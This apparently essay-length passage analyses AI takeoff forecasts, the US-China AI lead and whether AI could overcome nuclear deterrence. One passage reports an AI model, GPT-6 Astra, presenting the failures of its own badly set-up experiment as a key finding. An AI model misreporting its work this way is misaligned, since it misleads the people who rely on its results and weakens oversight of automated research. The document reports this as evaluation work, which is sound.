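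Errors in measuring how long tasks take people could affect the level of these time horizons much more than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data, allowing for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. The choice of tasks matters more for the growth rate. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that revising the task set shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The revised set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

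Multiplying the time a task takes humans by ten may not always make it harder for AI by the same amount, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that it does. It found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. AI systems' horizons passed through that range between 2023 and early 2025, which could make the trend over those years look steeper than it should. But the best horizon kept growing afterwards, from about an hour in early 2025 to 27 hours by November 2026, doubling about every four months.

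A trend is hard to calculate reliably from time horizons measured on different task sets, though, as the record of one forecast shows. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026) called her software forecasts much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In November METR reported a horizon of 27 hours, close to her original guess. A doubling time calculated from the 12-hour and 27-hour figures would be nearly eight months, more than twice METR's estimate. But that calculation is unreliable because METR switched to harder tasks in between, and its 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

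### Extending the line

If the trend continues, reaching a horizon of H hours would take 3.6 × log₂(H/27) months, where the logarithm is the number of doublings. The table also shows the result at the older rate of one doubling every seven months.

| Horizon | Doublings from 27 hours | At 3.6 months each | At 7 months each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A work month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 18 months |
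| A work year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |

Counting from November 2026, at the faster rate the horizon would reach a work month around September 2027 and a work year around September 2028. If the true starting horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR's estimate, both dates slip by only about four months, but a return to the older rate would delay the work year by almost two years.

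Extrapolations of this kind have been fairly accurate so far. In 2025, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extended a four-month doubling time, which its author called irresponsible, and projected a time horizon of one work month by the end of 2027. The newer figures bring that date forward by a few months.

Getting from this line to automated AI research takes several more assumptions:

- The trend has to continue into lengths that hardly anyone has tested, where good human times are expensive to collect.
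- Success on tasks that a program can score has to carry over to work that needs judgement, such as deciding which experiment to run.
- Some particular horizon has to be enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, admit that nobody knows which horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would.
- Failures have to be cheap to catch. An agent that fails half the time is useful if a test exposes each failure within minutes, but not if a wrong result sends a team in the wrong direction for a month.
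- The company has to be able to afford enough agents, and enough computing power for their experiments.

The third assumption can move a forecast a long way. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, cut the 80%-success horizon he thought necessary to automate coding from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, that judgement alone brings the date forward by nearly six months.

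A hard takeoff also requires that harder research problems, scarce chips and steps that must happen in order don't slow the automated research too much, and that the gains spread beyond AI research. A system that was brilliant at training models but mediocre at negotiation, military planning or biology would not be a superintelligence, although it might soon design one.

### Research speed inside the companies

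Records from AI companies avoid some of these assumptions because they concern real research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks assigned to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks writing inference code, the software that runs finished models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports bills of up to $23,000 a day.

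A 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a time horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. At METR's rate of growth, that puts the agents' performance on OpenAI's internal work about eleven months behind their performance on METR's tests. The comparison is crude because METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while researchers hand over whatever they need done. Researchers also probably hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hold the success rate down even while the agents were getting much better.

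The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), finds a larger gap by requiring more reliability. He estimates that OpenAI's agents reach 80% success only on internal tasks of about 12 minutes, and Google's on tasks of about 9 minutes. For the same models, extrapolations from METR's measurements give horizons 33 and 41 times as long. At METR's rate of growth, a 33-fold gap alone amounts to a delay of about a year and a half. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the extrapolations between June and October. That would be more damaging to the forecasts, because the delay would keep growing.

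Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may be impossible, which matters a great deal when the target is 80% success. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, an agent would need to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Naam answers another objection, that Anthropic may be well ahead of both companies, by asking Anthropic to publish comparable data.

In September, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But OpenAI warned in a September post on research acceleration that overall progress probably won't keep up with the growth in code written and experiments run, because research has many possible bottlenecks. People still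 set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

The evidence that moved forecasters most came from Anthropic, which METR investigated with unusually broad access for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's (2026) summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR measured this on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

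Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. Even the full evidence had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were very uncertain about how to combine it.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". The company would cross it if capabilities advanced twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI was plausibly the cause. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already met it, and calculates that superintelligence would arrive within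 a year if the acceleration compounds.

Tom Davidson of Forethought draws a narrower conclusion in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He updates strongly towards earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion afterwards. A moderate rise in capability recently produced a large rise in useful research labour, so that stage of the feedback loop looks stronger than he had thought. The extra labour then sped up progress without a shortage of experiments holding it back, which is evidence against computing power already being the bottleneck. But computing power could become the bottleneck at four or ten times the old pace, and he still considers an explosion "far from inevitable."

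### Why some forecasts cluster in 2027

The AI Futures Project, which had written the scenario *AI 2027*, changed its forecasts within days of METR's report. Before November, even Kokotajlo, whose timelines were the shortest in the group, gave only a 50% chance that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group defines its arrival as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect this in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

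Their reasoning starts from METR's estimate. If AI caused 80% of a doubling in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2^0.8). That is a much larger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. In Jones's equation, if duplicated effort lowers λ to 0.5, a company would need about three times as much research labour to progress 1.7 times as fast.

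The group then projected the date in several ways:

| Method | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
| --- | --- |
| Run the group's own model and keep only the runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, its judgement about which experiments are worth running | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growing boost to research from each extra ECI point | July or December 2027 |
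| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

These dates share much of their evidence, so they don't independently confirm one another. Several depend on METR's report or on Anthropic's data, and an error in either would move them together. With a 1.3-fold acceleration, the bottom of METR's range, the same calculation gives AI's contribution as 1.2 instead of 1.7. The group's own model also gives some reason to doubt the 1.7 figure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November below 4%. Lifland and colleagues sensibly ask mostly what was wrong with the model, but a result that surprising is also a reason to suspect the measurement. They published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors,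 though they doubt that these would change the main conclusions.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, gives much later dates. The institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens by 2100, experts gave a median answer of 2050, and superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events, gave a median answer of 2047.

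Some of the gap comes from the choice of milestone. A Superhuman AI Researcher only has to be good at AI research, while the panel's milestone requires success in every occupation on the list, so a single occupation that is hard to automate could delay it for years. The panel also answered in April and May, before METR's report on Anthropic and before OpenAI's figures showed that success on longer tasks had doubled.

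Different milestones explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project also forecasts "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and gives it a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. This milestone resembles the panel's. It is harder because it requires more than 90th-percentile performance, and easier because it covers "virtually all" tasks instead of every occupation, but the dates are still about two decades apart. A panellist who answers 2050 must expect either that automating AI research will take much longer, or that AI will take a long time to master other work after it has mastered research. Only the second view is a forecast of a soft takeoff, and we can't tell from the medians alone which view panellists hold.

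### Work that no program can score

The early forecasts are weakest for work that can't be scored automatically. Developers use reinforcement learning to train models on problems with checkable answers, rewarding each correct one. METR's main tasks also have checkable answers, so they cover the kind of work on which AI should improve fastest. In earlier research, METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running automatic checks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration after reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warns that it may not extend to work that is hard to verify.

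METR's November update included some work of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The failure at test design is more relevant here because designing a good test is close to the daily work of an AI researcher. Kinniment and colleagues did find that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

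METR (2026) reached a similar verdict on Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model it tested before release. It judged the model substantially better than the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR was uncertain whether the model could fully automate AI research but thought this unlikely.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tried the most direct test by giving models its own employees' work. The tasks included planning research projects, running pilot experiments and designing graphics. Staff graded the results by hand against the standards they apply to human work, with 100% meaning that Epoch would be willing to hand the task over to a model. In October the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the models are not necessarily 65% of the way to automation, because they may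 have met the easier requirements first. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

GPT-6 Astra set up an experiment on other AI models but allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Such a mistake would be especially harmful in automated research, because later experiments in a self-improvement loop without human reviewers could build on it.

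Epoch repeated the study in November with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a problem for any plan to have AI grade AI. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. A forecast that extrapolates from the ECI would place them about equally close to automating research.

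Epoch's results don't show that the 2027 forecasts are wrong. Fable 5.2 reached 82% in November, up from Fable 5.1's 65% in October, and a few more gains of that size would bring AI up to the employee standard on some tasks. Epoch also drops tasks once AI can do them. It had already removed basic chart-making, which Fable 5.1 usually got right on the first attempt, and now partly automates that work.

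## Would a small lead become a large one, and could it be kept?

Whoever automates AI research first will probably have rivals only a few months behind. How much that lead matters depends on how AI capability grows afterwards.

Suppose two rivals follow the same growth curve, one three months behind the other. If capability doubles every 3.6 months, METR's latest doubling time for time horizons, the leader is always about 1.8 times as capable as the follower (2^(3/3.6)). If growth is instead explosive, with an exponent r of 2 in the growth equation, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve's asymptote. The follower reaches the asymptote three months after the leader, so when the leader has m months left, it is (m + 3)/m times as capable. That ratio is 1.25 a year before the leader's asymptote, 4 a month before and 31 three days before.

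For most of that year, the leader has a smaller advantage under the explosive curve than under the exponential one. This reverses only about four months before the asymptote, so a government that judged the danger by the size of the lead might see nothing alarming until very late.

This illustration makes the strong assumptions that both rivals follow the same curve, the lag never changes and neither copies the other. The explosive curve also requires the generation time to shrink towards zero, which Ord thinks very unlikely. If capability could never double faster than once a month, the leader's advantage from a three-month lead would stop growing at about eightfold. If both rivals levelled off at the same capability, the follower would get there three months after the leader. The leader's advantage would then be large but brief, and of little use unless the leader acted on it in time.

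The lag itself could also grow. A follower that progressed at 80% of the leader's speed would go from 3 months behind to 5.4 months behind in a year. Delaney gives the usual reason to expect something like this in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, which is that a small lead could expand rapidly once one side automates AI research. But he also points out that no single threshold decides the contest, so a rival whose AI stays nearly as good as the leader's is unlikely to lose its power just because the leader reached superintelligence a week earlier.

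### Theft, copying and the movement of ideas

The quickest way to close a gap is to steal the leader's weights, the numbers a model learns in training that determine its behaviour. Delaney argues that if a laggard could still do this deep into an intelligence explosion, a large lead might never develop. But he also argues that a laggard short of computing power might be unable to compete even with the same model. With a ninth of the leader's chips, it could run only a ninth as many copies.

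A stolen model would also fall behind as the leader's systems improved. If capability doubled every month, a copy taken three months ago would be an eighth as capable as the leader's newest system. To keep up, the thief would need either continuing access or enough chips and expertise to improve the model at the leader's pace. A single theft could therefore matter a great deal in a slow takeoff but much less in a fast one.

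Distillation gives a follower less than theft does, but it requires no break-in. A strong "teacher" model answers questions or demonstrates tasks, and developers train a weaker model on the results. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and official documents, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found that distillation had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industry. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train a model from Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to companies short of chips because they pay for the answer to a hard question once and can reuse it many times.

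People close to the industry disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, leaned towards the second view in his testimony to a congressional committee (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*, 2026). He said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that Chinese laboratories have published innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

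How long the American lead lasts depends partly on how much Chinese progress is copied. A follower that depends on copying can come close to the leader but has trouble passing it, and the Shanghai researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, therefore divide Chinese capabilities into two parts. Homegrown capabilities come from China's own chips, talent and data. The rest derive from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage, returning staff and the use of American models in research. They want to know how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, which can't be worked out from today's gap in months, because Chinese progress would slow down too if most of it is copied.

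Published research and people who change jobs spread knowledge that a model's weights do not contain, such as which experiments failed. According to Chan, as many as half of the researchers represented at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2022 were Chinese. Publication can also help the leader. DeepSeek published a paper describing a method that reduces the computing power and memory its models need. The Chinese company Z.ai adopted the method, and American companies can read the paper too.

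Even a country without a major laboratory can stay fairly close to the leaders by using open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Such a country could fall much further behind if developers stopped releasing new open-weight models, and a company that believed it was entering a takeoff would have good reason to stop.

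### Computing power and secrecy

Computing power is harder to copy than a model. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and considers this more important than a few months' lead in research. A country with more chips can run more AI researchers and experiments, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces. As AI improves, each of these workers becomes more useful, so an advantage in chips increasingly becomes an advantage in speed and labour.

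Jones's equation gives a rough estimate of how much extra computing power speeds up research. If duplicated effort lowers λ to 0.5, a leader with nine times its rival's computing power does research three times as fast. A rival that started with the same software would need three years to repeat one year of the leader's progress, unless it could copy the results.

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its chips while the United States could not, which could remove most of the American advantage. If five American companies each had a fifth of the American total, each would have 1.8 times as much computing power as all of China, but with λ at 0.5 it would do research only about 1.3 times as fast as a single Chinese project. This comparison is too favourable to China, because American companies learn from one another and a Chinese project would have to take chips away from paying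 customers. But it shows that the national total matters much less for a takeoff than the amount one project can use.

The gap in computing capacity is even wider between the largest individual sites than between the national totals. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of energy for such sites but is constrained by its chips. Huawei makes far fewer than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. Money is another constraint. Chan contrasts the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone.

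A company can also protect its lead by keeping its best model to itself, which prevents rivals from training on the model's outputs but still lets the company use it for research. OpenAI and Anthropic already restrict the use of their models' outputs to train competitors, and Chan reports that American companies have begun sharing information to catch distillation campaigns. Withholding the model would work better, but the company would lose revenue that pays for more chips. It is more likely to accept that loss if it expects the model to produce a much better successor within months.

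Withheld models also make the size of the lead hard to know. If an American laboratory used each new model internally for three months before release, and Chinese laboratories released theirs at once, a public gap of seven months would mean a real gap of ten. If instead only the Chinese laboratories held their models back for three months, the real gap would be four. Rivals who can see only released models could be badly wrong about who is ahead and by how much.

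### Export controls

The United States has tried to keep its lead in computing power by restricting what China can buy. The first Trump administration stopped Huawei from using TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, and blocked sales to China of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. In 2022 and 2023 the Biden administration restricted exports of the best AI chips and of more chipmaking tools. According to AsiaOne, the US government announced on November 16, 2026, that it would tighten access to advanced chips again.

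Chan thinks these measures have slowed Chinese AI but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run. Before 2023, Nvidia had at least 90% of China's AI chip market. By 2025, Chinese suppliers had 41%, and Huawei accounted for about half of their sales. In April, Chan expected Huawei to make 750,000 of its newest Ascend chips in 2026. The main bottleneck is manufacturing. Without extreme ultraviolet machines, Chinese factories have to print fine patterns in several passes on older equipment, which spoils more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but commercial use is probably years away.

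Chinese chips are already good enough for some AI work. In December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. This is evidence that the chips can run a finished model, which is easier than training a frontier model from scratch, but running models will matter more if AI systems do the research.

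The value of export controls depends partly on the date of a takeoff. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, the controls will restrict China's supply of chips while its own factories are still struggling to make enough. If that happens in the 2040s, China will have had twenty years to build a chip industry that Washington cannot cut off, and the controls may have given it a strong motive to do so. Chinese laboratories also get around the controls. Chan attributes their strong performance partly to smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad, as well as to more efficient models.

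### The gap in late 2026

Every model at the frontier of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. Recent estimates are mostly in the lower part of this range. In September 2026, Tom's Hardware reported Mozilla's estimate that Chinese open-weight models were four months behind (*China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). By late November, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

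Some of this disagreement comes from how analysts measure the gap. Companies release models in steps, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* explains that an analyst can count from the next American model above the Chinese score, count from the one below it, or draw smooth lines through both countries' results. The first method makes the gap look too short, and the second makes it look too long.

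Abu Baker (2026) argued in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* that the United States could slow down for a month without losing its lead. In reply, a commenter compared the release dates of two models. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on October 23, scores 162 on the ECI. The first American model to exceed that score was GPT-5.5 Pro, released exactly six months earlier, on April 23. The true gap was probably a little over six months, because GPT-5.5 Pro was already above 162 when it appeared.

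The lead can also be measured in time. Epoch AI's newsletter of November 11 put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, 12 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, so 12 points equal about ten months of progress. But if progress is now twice as fast, as METR estimated for Anthropic's models, they amount to only about five months. When the leader speeds up, its lead measured in months can therefore shrink even if its lead in capability stays the same or grows.

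The best single estimate of the American lead is still about seven months, which is Epoch's long-run average and close to the result for Kimi. If both countries' time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, a seven-month lead would mean the best American models could handle tasks almost four times as long as those the best Chinese models could handle.

China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reports a performance gap of about 3%, the smallest on record. A small percentage gap in benchmark scores can still represent months of progress. On the ECI, a score 3% below 169 is about five points lower, or more than four months behind at the usual rate of improvement.

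The gap also varies by task. In a joint British and American evaluation of cyberattack ability in July, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). A follower that trains on a leader's outputs might match its ordinary coding but remain far behind at the tasks that matter most to an armed force. One evaluation of one model can't establish a general pattern, and the two governments that ran it had an interest in the result.

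### Would fast following work?

A follower doesn't need to match the leader's spending if it can wait for each breakthrough and imitate it cheaply. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and his coauthor Feldman argue in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that American strategy should depend on three questions: whether followers can imitate breakthroughs cheaply, whether AI will reach superintelligence or level off, and whether China is racing to the frontier. Each question has two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds.

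Catching up is easy if rivals can copy breakthroughs through espionage, leaked weights, distillation or clever training on older chips. It is hard if the lead depends not only on the model but also on less visible advantages, including chips, data centres, data and experienced staff. Sullivan and Feldman treat a self-reinforcing lead that nobody can ever close as the extreme version of the hard case, and they do not assume it.

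How useful a policy is depends on how far AI can advance and whether, and how, China can catch up. If superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing, it would make sense for the United States to tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them and protect weights and data centres from theft. If China can catch up because it has built a good alternative to American chips, chip controls achieve almost nothing. If it catches up through theft and distillation, controls can still delay it. If AI levels off and everyone can copy it, secrecy brings little benefit, so the United States might do better to license or give away safe versions of its systems before China spreads its own.

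Easy copying would also discourage investors, who would fund discoveries and see rivals take the profits. Investors haven't been discouraged on any large scale so far. American companies have spent enormous sums even though Chinese models usually match theirs within several months, which suggests that a short commercial lead is valuable or that investors expect it to grow.

A fast takeoff could also make copying less useful for catching up, even if copying became no harder. It takes time to steal and install a model, to collect enough of its answers or to rebuild a method from a paper. A follower that needs six months to do this can stay close to a slow-moving leader but will fall far behind a very fast one. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that the usual case for racing assumes that the winner controls AGI while its competitors do not. Imitation would soon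 end that situation if growth were slow, but if growth were very fast, the competitors could all have AGI and still be far behind.

### How competition could change the takeoff itself

Burtsev lets the relationship between rivals change the shape of the growth curve, which we have so far treated as something they simply follow. In a network of laboratories, gains can pass from one to another. Suppose each gain at one of two laboratories leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large in its own next cycle, and another 0.6 times as large at its rival. The gains would die out at either laboratory alone, where the reproduction number is 0.6, but they grow when the two are connected because the combined number is 1.2.

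Burtsev simulates three arrangements. In the first, closed laboratories share little and have short development cycles. In the second, an open ecosystem, laboratories put in less effort but learn a great deal from one another. In the third, global competition, rival blocs put in more effort but take longer to absorb one another's advances.

| Arrangement | Research effort | Delay before gains feed back | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
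| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed laboratories | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 6.1 |
| Open ecosystem | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 2.8 |
| Global competition | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 4.5 |

AGI arrives first under global competition, but superintelligence then arrives soonest in the open ecosystem, despite the lower effort. If that is right, the leaks that keep rivals close together might also speed up the takeoff for all of them, while secrecy might preserve one laboratory's lead but slow everyone down, including the leader.

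None of the three arrangements produces a hard takeoff, and the dates are not forecasts. Burtsev describes all the strategic parameters as illustrative, and nobody has measured how much of one laboratory's progress passes to another. He also changes effort, delay and sharing at the same time, so the table doesn't separate their effects. A real rivalry between states might combine them differently, for example with high effort, successful espionage and almost no open publication.

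## Could the leader gain military dominance over a nuclear-armed rival?

A lead in AI gives a state a military advantage only once it becomes a lead in weapons, and even a large lead in weapons may not be enough to dominate a nuclear power. A state too weak to win a conventional war can still deter an invasion if a few of its nuclear weapons would survive the opening attack. To dominate such a state, the leader would have to overcome its second-strike capability.

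### The argument from the Gulf War

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) attributes the American-led coalition's lopsided victory in the 1991 Gulf War to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years, including guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked in darkness and dust. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, roughly as many troops and tanks as the coalition, and plenty of time to dig in. An attacker normally needs three to five times as many soldiers to dislodge an entrenched army, but the coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

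He argues that superintelligence could produce a lead of that size within a few years. Billions of automated scientists and engineers, each smarter than the best human, would work on weapons day and night and might make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, the armies of the last century would have gone from horses and trenches to tanks in a couple of years, and to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles a couple of years later. Robot factories would then build the new weapons in enormous numbers. The argument doesn't depend on any single miraculous invention, since the coalition used none against Iraq.

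The gap in military technology is the lead multiplied by the speed-up. A century of progress in a decade is a tenfold speed-up, so a lead of two and a half years would put the leader 25 years ahead, about the same as in the Gulf War. The current American lead of about seven months would become a gap of less than six years. For seven months to become 25 years, weapons would have to improve 43 times as fast as they did in the twentieth century. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could be decisive if the intelligence explosion is rapid, but he bases this on particular capabilities, such as hacking that shuts down whole armed forces, drones that threaten every opposing leader, and new biological weapons.

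Iraq was also an easy opponent. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks the later Iraq War had already shown that armies unprepared for modern battle shouldn't fight a conventional war against an elite opponent. He expects AGI to bring smaller gains against an advanced military. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so after losing in the desert it had no comparable way to punish the victors.

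### Ways to defeat a nuclear deterrent

Aschenbrenner answers the nuclear objection directly. He thinks the leader could probably destroy a rival's deterrent before the rival used it, and suggests several ways of doing so:

- Better sensors, with AI to analyse their readings, could find the quietest submarines and the mobile missile launchers, which are safe today because they are so hard to find.
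- Missile defence could improve until hardly anything got through. He cites Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when Israel and its allies intercepted 99% of about 300 missiles and drones, and imagines factories building thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.
- Superhuman hacking could cripple much of the rival's armed forces, and some unknown technology might even deactivate nuclear weapons from a distance.
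- Millions or billions of drones the size of a mouse could slip into the rival's territory, then find its nuclear forces, sabotage them and cut them off from their commanders.

A 99% interception rate is less reassuring against nuclear missiles than against conventional ones. If a defence has a 99% chance of stopping each of 300 warheads, three get through on average, and the chance of stopping them all is only 5%. Mass production could supply a second interceptor for each warhead. If it were equally good and failed independently of the first, the chance of stopping all 300 would rise to 97%. But a decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next, so the real improvement would be smaller.

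### Fearon's reply

The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not reverse the change that nuclear weapons made to warfare. Following the strategist Thomas Schelling, he thinks these weapons were revolutionary because a state can use them to devastate an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, a country's safety from invasion depended on the size of its forces relative to the enemy's, and so ultimately on its population, wealth and allies. North Korea has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion.

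Fearon compares earlier conflicts to wrestling matches, which a stronger wrestler can win even if he cares less about the prize. He compares intense conflicts between nuclear powers to auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid. Kim Jong Un, for example, probably cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him. If this is right, however rich AI made the leading country, it couldn't safely invade a nuclear power unless AI also took away the weaker side's ability to raise the risk of nuclear war.

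Military dominance over a nuclear-armed rival would require either a strike that destroyed its nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. To carry out the strike, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, road-mobile launchers, bombers that might be in the air, and buried stores of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work as planned in an operation that nobody can rehearse under real conditions. If success took 1,000 independent steps and each were 99.9% reliable, the whole plan would work only 37% of the time. At 99.99% it would work 90% of the time, leaving a 10% chance of losing cities. A real plan would have backups for many of the steps, so the true odds could be better. More damagingly, Fearon argues that nobody could know the odds, because there is no real test data on such an event and even an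 AGI's simulations would depend on assumptions that nobody could check.

The rival would also respond, and it would have many options even without AGI of its own:

- It could deploy more decoys, and move its forces at random.
- It could air-gap its command systems more rigorously, which means cutting them off from outside networks, and protect its radio messages with printed tables of random codes.
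- It could put missile submarines in places where anti-submarine forces can't follow, such as Lake Baikal in Russia or Lake Qinghai in China.
- It could get around missile defences with manoeuvring hypersonic missiles, orbital weapons or nuclear torpedoes, or by smuggling small warheads into the attacker's cities in advance.

Fearon points out that smugglers bring huge volumes of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack its airfields. He thinks the effects of a cyberattack on command systems would be temporary, so the attacker would have to follow it with a physical attack or bring down the government.

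### Can a computer find everything that hides?

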